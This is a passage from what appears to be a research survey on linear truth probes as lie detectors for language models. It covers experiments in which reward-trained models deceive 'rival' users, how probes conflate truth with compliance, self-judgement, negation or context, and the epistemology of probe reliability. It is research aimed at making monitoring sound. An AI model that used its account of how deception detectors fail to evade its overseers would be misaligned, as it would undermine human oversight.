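| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, where the model should be truthful, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Training a probe on these trials to read the bit therefore produces the same probe as training it to read the prescribed answer, because the examples and labels are identical. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a truth probe on ally trials and then use it to catch the model deceiving rivals.

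On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit. To score the probe as a truth probe, we take every pair of rival trials in which one bit is 1 and the other is 0, and count how often the trial with the 1 has the higher reading. To score it as a probe for the prescribed answer, we take the same pairs and count how often the trial with the 0 has the higher reading. Each pair counts towards one score or the other (a tie counts half towards each), so

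AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores 0.2 for truth must, by arithmetic, score 0.8 for the prescribed answer, whatever the model computes. The low score is therefore no evidence that the model no longer represents the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train three copies of Gemma-2-9B until they deceived rivals in every evaluation trial. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials. Probes fitted on a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the bit as the label throughout, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the models had learned to hide the truth.

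An overseer who reversed the readings of a probe fitted on ally trials would rank the rival trials almost perfectly but get the ally trials wrong. To decide when to reverse them, the overseer would already have to know whether the model was in a situation where it deceives. A mixed probe is supposed to work for both kinds of user, but Jayabahu didn't keep the scores on new ally trials that would confirm this.

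A probe can still track truth when another feature coincides with it perfectly in the training data. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. In Gemma, ally-fitted probes ranked the rival trials correctly at earlier layers, and the reversal appeared only at later layers. An experimenter with only the ally trials couldn't have predicted which of these results would occur.

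### Refitted and frozen probes

Fitting a new probe for each condition can be misleading even when the model's weights don't change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and left it unchanged, and also fitted a new probe for each of the other 14 wordings, using that wording's ally trials.

Under one wording, the new probe and the frozen one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Across the 14 wordings, the new probes' scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. Much of the variation in the new probes' scores came from the probes themselves, so those scores alone could wrongly suggest that certain wordings had made the model hide the bit.

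A frozen probe isn't always the better choice. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on mixed trials to a harder version of the game, the score fell as low as 0.282, although new probes fitted on that version reached 1.000. A frozen probe can therefore score low when the information is still present but encoded differently.

### What the game leaves open

The main weakness of the experiment is that the prompt states the bit. A probe that recovers it might be detecting a copy carried forward from the prompt, which would be little evidence of what the model holds true. In the harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Mixed probes on Gemma stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This makes simple copying less likely. But none of the models in the harder version deceived rivals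 reliably, so that version doesn't reproduce the main result.

The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is also uneven because the mixed probes had 700 training examples and the ally probes only about 350, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. More ally trials would not have separated the labels but might have changed which feature the probe picked up. The mixed probes also needed rival trials with correct labels, and an overseer who hasn't yet caught a model deceiving anyone may not have any.

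Finally, recovering the bit doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu shifted the activations of a reward-trained Gemma model along the direction found by mixed fitting, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a model that had only been told to deceive, the direction from ally trials influenced the answers more than the one from mixed trials, although it recovered the bit less accurately. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement, the perfect score is therefore not yet evidence of a belief.

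### The model's own judgement

Another feature that coincides with truth is the model's own judgement of whether its answer is correct. Models tend to label their right answers correct and their wrong ones incorrect, so a probe trained to detect correct answers could easily detect this judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the model misjudges its answer.

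Four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, with eight attempts at each question. Where a model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to one verdict, yes or no, for both answers. The answers fell into four groups:

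| | The model endorses it | The model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Of the four groups, only B and C can show whether a probe reads correctness or the model's judgement. A probe for correctness should rank B above C, and a probe for the model's judgement should do the reverse.

Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before asking for a verdict, and found a direction by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, without using the verdicts. Lu then tested the maths direction on films and the films direction on maths in each of four models. In all eight tests, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected more often than not, in 56.7% to 87.4% of pairs (an AUROC for correctness of 0.13 to 0.43).

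Lu also tried to separate the two properties. If A, B, C and D now stand for the average activations in each group, then

judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

Each direction compares groups that differ in one property and share the other. Their sum is A − D, the difference between the two groups where correctness and judgement agree, so a direction learned from those groups mixes both properties. When transferred between maths and films, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than guessing. The pattern held on two standard sets of multiple-choice questions and remained after adjusting for the length and probability of the answers.

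Lu chose cases where the model was confident and had given both right and wrong answers, so the results don't measure how often correctness and judgement conflict in ordinary use. The study also tested only directions based on averages, and another kind of probe might do better.

How bad this is depends on what the overseer wants to know. If the model's verdict expresses a belief, group C consists of false beliefs, and a probe that ranks them highly is measuring the model's beliefs correctly. That could be enough to catch a model saying something it doesn't believe, but not to give an overseer the answer to a question that nobody can check. As Lu points out, though, the verdict may instead reflect how familiar or fluent an answer is, or simply a commitment to it. The models also had no incentive to misreport their verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would follow a model's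 stated judgement or its real one if the two differed.

### Making truth and its rivals disagree

Once researchers think of a feature that a probe might detect instead of truth, they can often add cases that separate the two. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test made up of easy questions about events before a model's training data ends and questions about later events. The model will get most of the first group right and most of the second wrong, so a probe could predict whether an answer is correct by detecting a recent year in the question. Researchers can fix this by adding obscure questions about earlier events that the model gets wrong. The paper also compares each probe with a classifier that uses only simple features of the prompt, such as its length, its topic and the year it mentions. A probe on the activations is evidence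 of something inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier.

A probe might also succeed because some questions are easy for every model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's activations, using the roughly 20% of cases where the two models' correctness labels differ. If the probe on the model's own activations does better on these cases, the easiness of the questions can't fully explain its success.

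In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight probes from earlier work and three features the probes might be detecting instead of truth: how likely an answer is, whether it agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and whether it complies with an instruction. For each feature, they built a test in which the feature goes with the false answer instead of the true one. In the compliance test, for example, the prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

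The table gives the AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes, including a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood test | Character test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, given as replies in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
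| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| The new probe's training data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained the new probe on simple statements, but they added questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly. The true answers to these questions were unlikely and broke the instruction, so a probe that tracked likelihood or compliance would have got them wrong. Since the training data was designed to rule out both alternatives, the new probe's perfect scores are not very surprising. It is more impressive that the probe also scored 0.976 when both true and false answers followed a prompt that assigned the model a character who denies basic facts.

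On a different model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the characters who deny facts. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further rivals they haven't identified.

### What a fair test needs

Some of these results show only that a probe was not identified, meaning that its training data fitted more than one account of what it reads. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems and the argument from perfect aliasing are both of this kind. Such a probe may still read truth and give perfectly sensitive readings. But the overseer has no good reason to think so, much like the patient who trusts a discredited medical test that happens to be accurate.

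An experiment has to vary a fact to show that a reading is insensitive to it. Farquhar and colleagues used both positive and negative film reviews, and the probes that had picked up "Banana" and "Shed" gave readings that didn't depend on whether a review was positive or negative. In Jayabahu's game, the final-layer readings on rival trials did change with the bit, but in the wrong direction. Both results show that particular probes failed to track the truth in particular settings, but the activations still contained information about it, since other probes recovered it.

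Lu's results and the compliance test compare right and wrong answers while the facts stay the same, and in arithmetic the facts could not have been different (7 and 6 could not have made 11). They show directly that a probe ranks some false answers above true ones. This is a problem for globalised safety, but only indirect evidence about sensitivity.

A fair test therefore needs cases where truth and the rival feature disagree, and preferably both true and false statements, each with and without the rival feature. If the two always disagree, a score near 0 shows that the probe doesn't follow truth, but it might follow anything that accompanies the rival feature in that test, such as a type of bracket. If the prompt can supply the fact, the experimenter should also run a test that changes only the fact.

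No test can include every property that a probe might track instead of truth, because countless properties coincide with truth on any finite set of examples. The most important ones to test are those that could easily differ from truth in the cases where the overseer will use the probe. For a probe meant to catch deception, compliance with instructions is an obvious candidate, since a model might deceive people because it was told to.

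An experimenter testing whether separating the labels helps should also give both probes the same number of training examples. Tests of whether a model has changed should report results from a frozen probe alongside refitted ones, and check separately whether the model uses what they recover. The hardest requirement is to find labelled cases in which a model deceives someone about something it had to work out for itself. Jayabahu's three attempts to produce such a model by training it with rewards all failed.

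## Small changes in negation, wording and context

An experimenter can separate truth from a rival feature only after thinking of that feature. The safety condition suggests a more general test, which is to change the case slightly and see whether the reading is still right. Suppose a probe gives "The city of Paris is in France" a high reading but gives a wrong one when someone adds "not", mistypes a letter or puts another sentence in front. The first reading may have been right only by luck.

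But the error alone doesn't show this. The changed case might be too remote to count, or the model might no longer be able to judge the statement. A smudged or badly translated sentence can baffle someone who knows where Paris is, and we wouldn't conclude that they had been guessing all along.

### Negation

Earlier, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein found that a probe performed at about chance on negated sentences. The probe was a small neural network of a kind introduced by Azaria and Mitchell. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, also failed to generalize to negated sentences.

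These cases would be hard to dismiss as remote. "Paris is not in France" answers the same question as "Paris is in France", so errors about it count even under a narrow version of globalised safety, which includes errors about neighbouring propositions.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They proposed that truth takes up two dimensions in a model's activations instead of one. Along a general direction, g, true sentences lie further than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along a second direction, d, true sentences lie further than false ones if they are affirmative, but the order is reversed if they are negated. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

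t·g + t·s·d

Among affirmative sentences, going from false to true moves the activations along g + d. Among negated sentences, it moves them along g − d. A probe that compares the averages of true and false affirmative sentences will therefore take g + d as its truth direction. It will rank negated sentences correctly only if

(g + d)·(g − d) = |g|² − |d|²

is positive, which means that g has to be longer than d. If d is longer, the probe ranks them backwards. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels d and leaves g.

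The product t·s is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the corresponding sentences about Australia. So d seems to record whether the city is in the country named, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

Bürger and colleagues focused on layer 12. Poulis and colleagues looked at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the results varied with depth. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on affirmative city sentences had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions, so it ranked almost every false sentence above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked the negated sentences correctly. At layer 7, d accounted for about 38% of the variation connected with truth and g for only about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 g accounted for more than d, whose share was falling.

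Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing and not a universal fact about truth directions. The formula itself seems to survive this criticism, though. If d is longer than g in the early layers and shorter later on, the formula predicts a reversal followed by a recovery, which is what they found. (The match is only approximate, since they trained their probes by logistic regression instead of comparing averages.)

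Whether early-layer readings are safe depends on which version of safety is used. Suppose an overseer relies on a probe at layer 7 that tracks whether the city is in the country named. Its high reading for "Paris is in France" could not easily have been wrong, because an affirmative sentence of this kind is true whenever the city is in that country. The reading may well be safe on Sosa's version, which concerns only the proposition believed. It is not safe on the globalised version, because the same probe also gives a high reading to the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

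The error comes from the overseer's choice of layer, and we shouldn't infer from it that the model is confused about Paris. At layer 7, the model has not yet accounted for the negation. An overseer who knew about the reversal could also correct for it by flipping the reading whenever the sentence contains "not". This is easier than correcting the reading in the game of allies and rivals, where the overseer had to know whether the model was deceiving someone, but it would require a rule for "fails to", "hardly" and every other way of denying something.

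*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction and that more capable models have clearer ones, particularly for negation. Probes trained on plain statements transferred well to simple logical variations of them. Part of the early trouble with negation may therefore have come from the models researchers used.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the earlier failures came from the probes or the activations by training new probes on the negated sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, these worked as well as probes for the original sentences. The activations evidently contained the information the probes needed, and Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the trained probes. But their test was easier than Azaria and Mitchell's because it mixed all the topics before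 dividing the sentences into training and test sets, instead of holding out whole topics.

They also asked the model directly whether each statement was correct, and negation did make its answers noticeably less accurate. So for negated statements, a suitable probe can be more accurate than the model's answers.

### Counting and added instructions

Some changes leave the facts alone and make the sentence harder to check. Poulis and colleagues wrote a series of statements that all depend on knowing which country a city is in:

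- "The city of Paris is in France."
- A sentence that joins two such facts, one about Paris and one about Dortmund.
- "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."
- "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

At layer 25, probes trained on the single facts transferred well to the joined sentences and to lists of two cities, but poorly to lists of five. Training on a harder sentence didn't help much. A probe trained on lists of two scored almost 1 on new lists of two but only 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on lists of five reached only 0.82 on new lists of five. Nearly all of the drop between two cities and five appeared when the third city was added. The model can check that both cities in a list of two are in France, but it has to count when there are three.

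Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, worked well on other one-operation equations, less well on those with two operations and worse still on those with three.

Poulis and colleagues argue that the low transfer can't be because the model is unable to do the task, since a probe trained on lists of five can partly separate the true ones from the false. But that probe's score of 0.82 is well below 1, and they didn't check whether the model could answer such questions itself. The probe reads the activations at the end of the sentence, before the model has written out any working. The model may not have finished counting by then, which would leave little or nothing for a probe to read.

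We can learn little about the probe's readings of simple statements from its errors about these lists. A person can know where Munich is and still miscount the German cities in a list. Counting the cities takes a different method, which combines recall with counting, so a miscount is not an error that the person could easily have made about where Munich is. The errors do matter to an overseer who wants to use the probe on complicated claims, which are the ones people most need help with.

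Even adding a short instruction can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual sentences, the truth direction in this format was almost at right angles to the direction for the bare sentences. When they applied probes trained on bare sentences to the new format, the AUROC for single facts and their negations fell sharply at some layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions.

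The statement is the same, and asking the model to judge it hardly makes the model less able to do so. This is therefore better evidence against the probe than the lists of cities are. An overseer could also easily make this change without noticing, by training the probe on a list of plain statements and then using it in a conversation.

In a control experiment, replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference, but removing "Answer" altogether brought the direction back close to the original one. This suggests that the direction moves because the probe reads activations just before the model replies, when they help produce the reply as well as represent the statement. Putting the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." before the statement and "Answer:" also moved the direction, though by less. An overseer could reasonably treat readings before and after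 a request for an answer as coming from two methods and train a probe for each.

### Text unlike the training data

Haller and colleagues went on to ask what happens when a statement keeps its meaning but looks less and less like the text that a model learned from. They took four collections of statements and questions and altered them in several ways:

- inserting, deleting or replacing between one and five characters;
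- adding stray punctuation, at its densest after every fifth character;
- changing the word order to that of Yoda in *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have";
- translating them by machine into French and Spanish.

They measured how unusual each version of the statements was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the words of a text. Perplexity seems to be a reasonable stand-in for distance from the training text. For OLMo, whose training text is public, versions with a higher average perplexity tended to contain fewer sequences of words that were common in that text (a correlation of −0.69).

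The researchers trained over 2,000 probes on ten models, some linear and some small neural networks, and fitted new ones for each kind of alteration. They compared both types with the model's own verdict, which they measured by showing it six examples, asking whether the statement was correct and recording the probability of each answer. All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simplest statements in Llama 3.1 8B. All three got worse as perplexity rose.

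Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as the slope of a line relating AUROC to perplexity. They call the slopes standardised, but some are well below −1, so they aren't correlations and are useful mainly for comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, the slope for the neural-network probe was −0.43 for simple statements, −0.46 for questions about common misconceptions, −0.77 for elementary science and −1.76 for a selection of exam questions. Among the exam subjects, professional medicine declined most steeply, followed by high-school history, perhaps because their questions are much longer than most.

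When Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their normal form, the probe's score started higher but declined about as fast. They conclude that the model's knowledge is itself brittle, and that this may explain why small changes to a prompt can affect its performance.

The results for different sizes of model complicate this conclusion. The table gives the slopes for the simplest statements in three Llama models.

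| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | The model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

In the two smaller models, the accuracy of the verdicts fell faster than that of the probes, so the altered statements were harder for the models to judge. In the largest model, the accuracy of the probes fell much faster than that of the verdicts. If the alterations had destroyed the information about whether a statement was true, the accuracy of the verdicts should have fallen sharply too. The model probably still contained that information or could compute it, but not in a form that these probes could detect.

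One possible reason is that Haller and colleagues mostly tested the same six layers in every model: 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from the end and the last. The largest model has 80 layers, so they skipped most of its second half. They also applied the probes at the end of the bare statement, while the model answered only after processing examples and a question, so it had more opportunity to interpret the damaged text.

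A statement with a single typing error is close to the original case, since people make such errors all the time. But changing a single letter can also turn "Iran" into "Iraq", and random editing will sometimes make changes like this, so not every altered statement keeps its truth value. People don't put a comma or a dash after every fifth character, and Haller and colleagues say that they chose such alterations as a tool and not as a realistic test. Translation may be the most important change on the list, because French and Spanish are ordinary ways of saying something. It did more harm than its small effect on perplexity would suggest, though a machine translation can also change the meaning.

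A more basic reason not to treat the decline as a failure of safety is that safety concerns only false beliefs, and the AUROC can fall without producing any. Some false statements may be getting higher readings, which would matter for safety because the overseer could come to believe them. But true statements may instead be getting lower readings because the model no longer recognises what they say. The overseer would then fail to believe a true statement, which is a failure of adherence. The AUROC doesn't distinguish these cases. To do so, Haller and colleagues would have had to fix a cutoff on the original statements and report separately how many true and false statements passed it after each alteration.

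If a badly garbled sentence leaves the model with no belief, that doesn't make its belief about the clean sentence lucky. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock is lucky, because a minute later the clock would be just as easy to read but wrong. But a person who can't read a working clock through a dirty window may know the time once the window is clean.

### Redrawing the boundary of truth

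An overseer who trains a probe must also decide how to handle statements that are neither true nor false in the ordinary way. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds. Fictional statements come from well-known stories, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Synthetic statements use invented names that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

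They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one kind of statement, for example the synthetic ones, into the "true" group, trained the probe again, and counted how many real truths it no longer accepted. They call these cases retractions. Across 21 open models, the median rate was below 2% for statements about cities, below 4% for the medical uses of drugs and below 8% for definitions of words. (An earlier version of the paper, with 16 models, reported that up to 40% of judgements about definitions flipped, but the later figures replace it.)

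This experiment changes only the overseer's instrument, while the world, the statement and the model's activations stay the same. It still bears on safety, because the overseer could easily have drawn the line elsewhere, and it would be worrying if the reading for "Surat is in India" depended on what the overseer had decided about Norminsk. The low rates suggest that the reading usually doesn't depend on that decision.

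The models' own answers were much less stable. Dies and colleagues gave each model a prompt containing statements to be taken as true, some of them synthetic or fictional, and asked it to classify other statements. They then counted the true statements that the model had accepted without this prompt but now rejected. The table gives the median rates across the models. It has two figures for synthetic statements because the researchers generated the invented names in two ways, imitating either real names or fictional ones.

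| Statements added to the list | Cities | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, names like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, names like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, only those true in the story | 17% | 29% |

The two tests don't show that a model's internal representation of truth is steadier than its answers, because the prompt changes the activations and the relabelling doesn't. To know whether a probe would have held steady when the answers didn't, we would need probe readings taken after the same prompt.

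The prompt is also odd, since people rarely vouch for the location of a made-up place like Norminsk. Even so, nonsense about other places gives no reason to stop accepting that Surat is in India, so these are real mistakes, and the models could judge the same statements just before. The mistakes are again failures to accept a truth. In their answers, the models generally switched less often from rejecting a statement to accepting it.

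Many of the retracted statements were already borderline. They included claims that a violin is a string and that Lima is in the United States, which is true of the Lima in Ohio. Others used rare words or left out a medical qualification. If a slight change in a sentence's meaning would make it false, a change in the reading does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

### The sentences that come before

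Context can change what a model ought to conclude, and a probe's reading should then change too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to context as they should. In one set of examples, the prompt describes a picture that the model can't see. It gives a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and then a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". The reading for the hypothesis should rise when the premise supports it and fall when the premise contradicts it.

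This tests sensitivity more directly than most probe experiments do, because the prompt supplies the fact and the experimenter can change it without retraining the model.

Replacing the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters should not affect the probe's reading. Schouten and colleagues tested this by dividing the change in the reading after each replacement by the change the real premise causes. If a relevant premise raises the reading by 0.2 and random characters move it by 0.1, the error is 0.5. This allows a fair comparison between probes that react strongly to everything and probes that barely react.

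The tests covered four kinds of probe, some trained with labels and some without, on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The probes' readings generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant premises often changed them too, and the kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the type of statement. Adding an unrelated sentence creates a case about as close to the original as possible, because almost every sentence a model processes in use follows others. It also leaves the statement intact and easy to judge. A large error here therefore counts heavily against a probe, although a small change that doesn't cross the overseer's cutoff would be harmless.

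The correct response is less clear when the prompt denies a premise that the model has good reason to accept. In a second set of examples, based on school science, the prompt may say that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect before asking which month has its shortest day. A model could accept the denial, which should then remove or reverse the premise's effect on the hypothesis. Or it could ignore the denial and rely on its own assessment of the premise. Schouten and colleagues score both kinds of consistency and point out that no probe can score perfectly on both. The kind an overseer should prefer depends on whether the probe is meant to show what follows from the prompt or what the model treats as true regardless of the prompt.

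They also shifted the activations for a premise along the truth direction and found that this affected where the hypothesis fell on the same direction. So the model seems to use the direction when it uses one sentence to judge another. This is some evidence for Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement, and it doesn't depend on making the model answer "yes" or "no".

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction. For each statement, they instructed the model to write one passage supporting it and another refuting it, and recorded the activations just before each passage began. They then subtracted the activations for the false position from those for the true one, which gave a direction without training a probe. They did this with and without a relevant text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, and calculated the angle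 between the two directions.

In all four models, the angle between the truth directions with and without context was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, fell sharply towards the middle layers, and then levelled off or rose again, without ever reaching zero. If context turns the direction by an angle θ without changing its length, the separation between true and false statements along the original direction is multiplied by cos θ, so half of it remains at 60 degrees and none at 90. A moderate turn therefore weakens a fixed probe without reversing it, and a probe from the middle layers should work best. Context also tended to lengthen the direction, which would offset some of the loss.

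Texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the truth direction the most. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned it between 13 and 22 degrees further than irrelevant or meaningless texts did. Texts that agreed with the model's training turned it less, often less than irrelevant ones did.

Such a turn is not always a sign of instability, because a believer who responds to evidence should be affected more by a text that disputes the belief than by gibberish. In the two smaller models, however, irrelevant text turned the truth direction at least as much as relevant text did for most kinds of statement, although relevant text lengthened it more.

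We also don't know how well the angle reflects what the model believes. Adarsh and colleagues kept only the statements for which the model had followed all its instructions, so it would argue either side of each one when told to. The direction may partly represent the side it had been told to take. Changes in the angle didn't consistently go with changes in the probability that the model would answer "True" or "False", so we can't infer from a large turn that the model's belief had changed.

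In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) combine the results of many small changes of context into one score. They start from an idea in formal epistemology that a belief is stable if it remains probable enough given anything else the believer doesn't reject. For a statement P, they go through every other statement x in the same collection that a probe doesn't classify as false, and take the probe's reading for "Given x, P." The score is the share of these readings that stay above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest reading of any statement the probe classifies as true.

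Suppose a model's readings for "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" are similar, but the model doesn't rule out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is more fragile, even though the two beliefs look equally strong separately. Across 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for the uses of drugs and 0.74 for definitions. A statement's own reading explained less than half of the variation in its score.

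A score of 0.88 means that about one in eight of the other statements brought the reading below the threshold. A statement about one city's location usually has no bearing on another's, so many of these drops are probably mistakes, though they may come from the probe rather than the model. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad had to train a separate probe for the "Given x, P" sentences, and a low reading could reflect the awkward wording. Different models tended to have unexpectedly low scores for the same statements, but this doesn't show whether the mistakes come from the models or the probes, because every model had the same statements and the same kind of probe.

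Conversations in which someone repeatedly challenged the models provide better evidence. Among beliefs with similar readings, those with lower scores shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The score therefore seems to measure something about the model as well as the probe. It doesn't measure safety, because a false belief can be as stable as a true one. For a true belief, it comes closest to measuring adherence.

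## Whether a probe's failure is the model's failure

Suppose an overseer uses a probe trained on sentences about cities, and it gives a high reading to a false answer in a conversation. The model may represent the answer as true, or it may represent it as false and the probe may be the wrong instrument for detecting that. Sensitivity and safety don't settle which, because both conditions hold fixed the method that produces a belief, and we could describe that method as using this probe, as using some linear probe, or as whatever the model itself does to represent truth.

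### The generality problem

The same difficulty arises for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, so we can't ask how often they lead to the truth. We can only ask this about a type of process, and these events belong to countless types. The generality problem is to say which type's reliability determines whether Smith's belief is justified. Seeing is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more so. But because a window pane is solid, Smith is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable.

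Conee and Feldman insist that the answer follow from a general rule. Otherwise a reliabilist is like someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, but decides what made a horse suitable only after it has won.

One possible rule is to choose the narrowest type of process. Suppose only elm leaves have a certain number of tiny notches. Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. Only an elm looks exactly like that, so the narrowest type, which leads from this exact appearance to this belief, never produces an error. Under this rule, Jones's numerology is therefore as reliable as an expert's judgement.

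Baker-Hytch (2018) shows in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that sensitivity and safety have the same problem. Lizzie believes it is raining because her roommate Laura has just come in from the rain and told her so. If Lizzie's method is trusting testimony, then other people who might have misinformed her count against her belief. If it is trusting Laura about weather that Laura has just seen, Lizzie could hardly have been wrong. Williamson has conceded that his version of safety faces this problem. *On Relativizing the Sensitivity Condition to Belief-Formation Methods* (2024) argues that sensitivity can't escape it either, however broadly or narrowly we describe the method.

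The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) surveys the main replies to the generality problem. Some philosophers rely on common sense, and in one experiment people largely agreed on how to describe the ways that characters in short films reached their conclusions, but people have no common-sense way to describe what a probe does. Alvin Goldman doubts that we need a unique description. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it. An overseer can likewise measure a probe's success rate without solving the generality problem, but this doesn't help with kinds of statement on which the overseer hasn't tested the probe.

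The most useful reply for language models comes from Lyons. *Algorithm and Parameters* takes the relevant type to be the step-by-step procedure that actually produced the belief, together with any general variables that affected it, such as the lighting. If one person multiplies two numbers by looking up the answer in a table and another does it by repeated addition, they use different methods even though they get the same result. Lyons designed the account for human psychology and for reliabilism, and doesn't promise that it will suit Nozick's theory. Applied to a language model, though, it implies that the model's method depends on what the model computes and uses, not on what a probe can extract.

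### Two beliefs and two methods

The overseer relies on the probe to form a belief about what the model holds true, so the probe's training data and layer are part of the overseer's method. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer alone can determine whether a probe trained on affirmative sentences ranks negated ones correctly or backwards. The model's own belief, if it has one, would be the same even if nobody had trained a probe. So a probe trained on cities can fail a condition for knowledge that the model's own representation of truth meets.

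An overseer could easily abuse the distinction between a probe's failure and the model's. After every wrong reading, they could train another probe with the right labels and announce that it had found what the model really held true. No result could then count as a failure of the model's representation. A probe's name can also assume what has yet to be shown. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that developers present some probes as deception detectors, although those probes learned only to detect lies from their training data.

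We can attribute a failure to the probe only if we have an independent reason to think the model has a representation of truth that the probe missed. Researchers disagree about whether models have one such representation or many.

### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue for many truth directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three open models answer questions from seven collections covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each collection, they trained a linear probe to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Probes transferred between similar collections of factual questions, but the biology and arithmetic probes worked poorly on other collections, and transfer between most other pairs was also poor.

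They also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. They then trained sparse probes, which give most activations a weight of zero. In most pairs, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of the activations they relied on.

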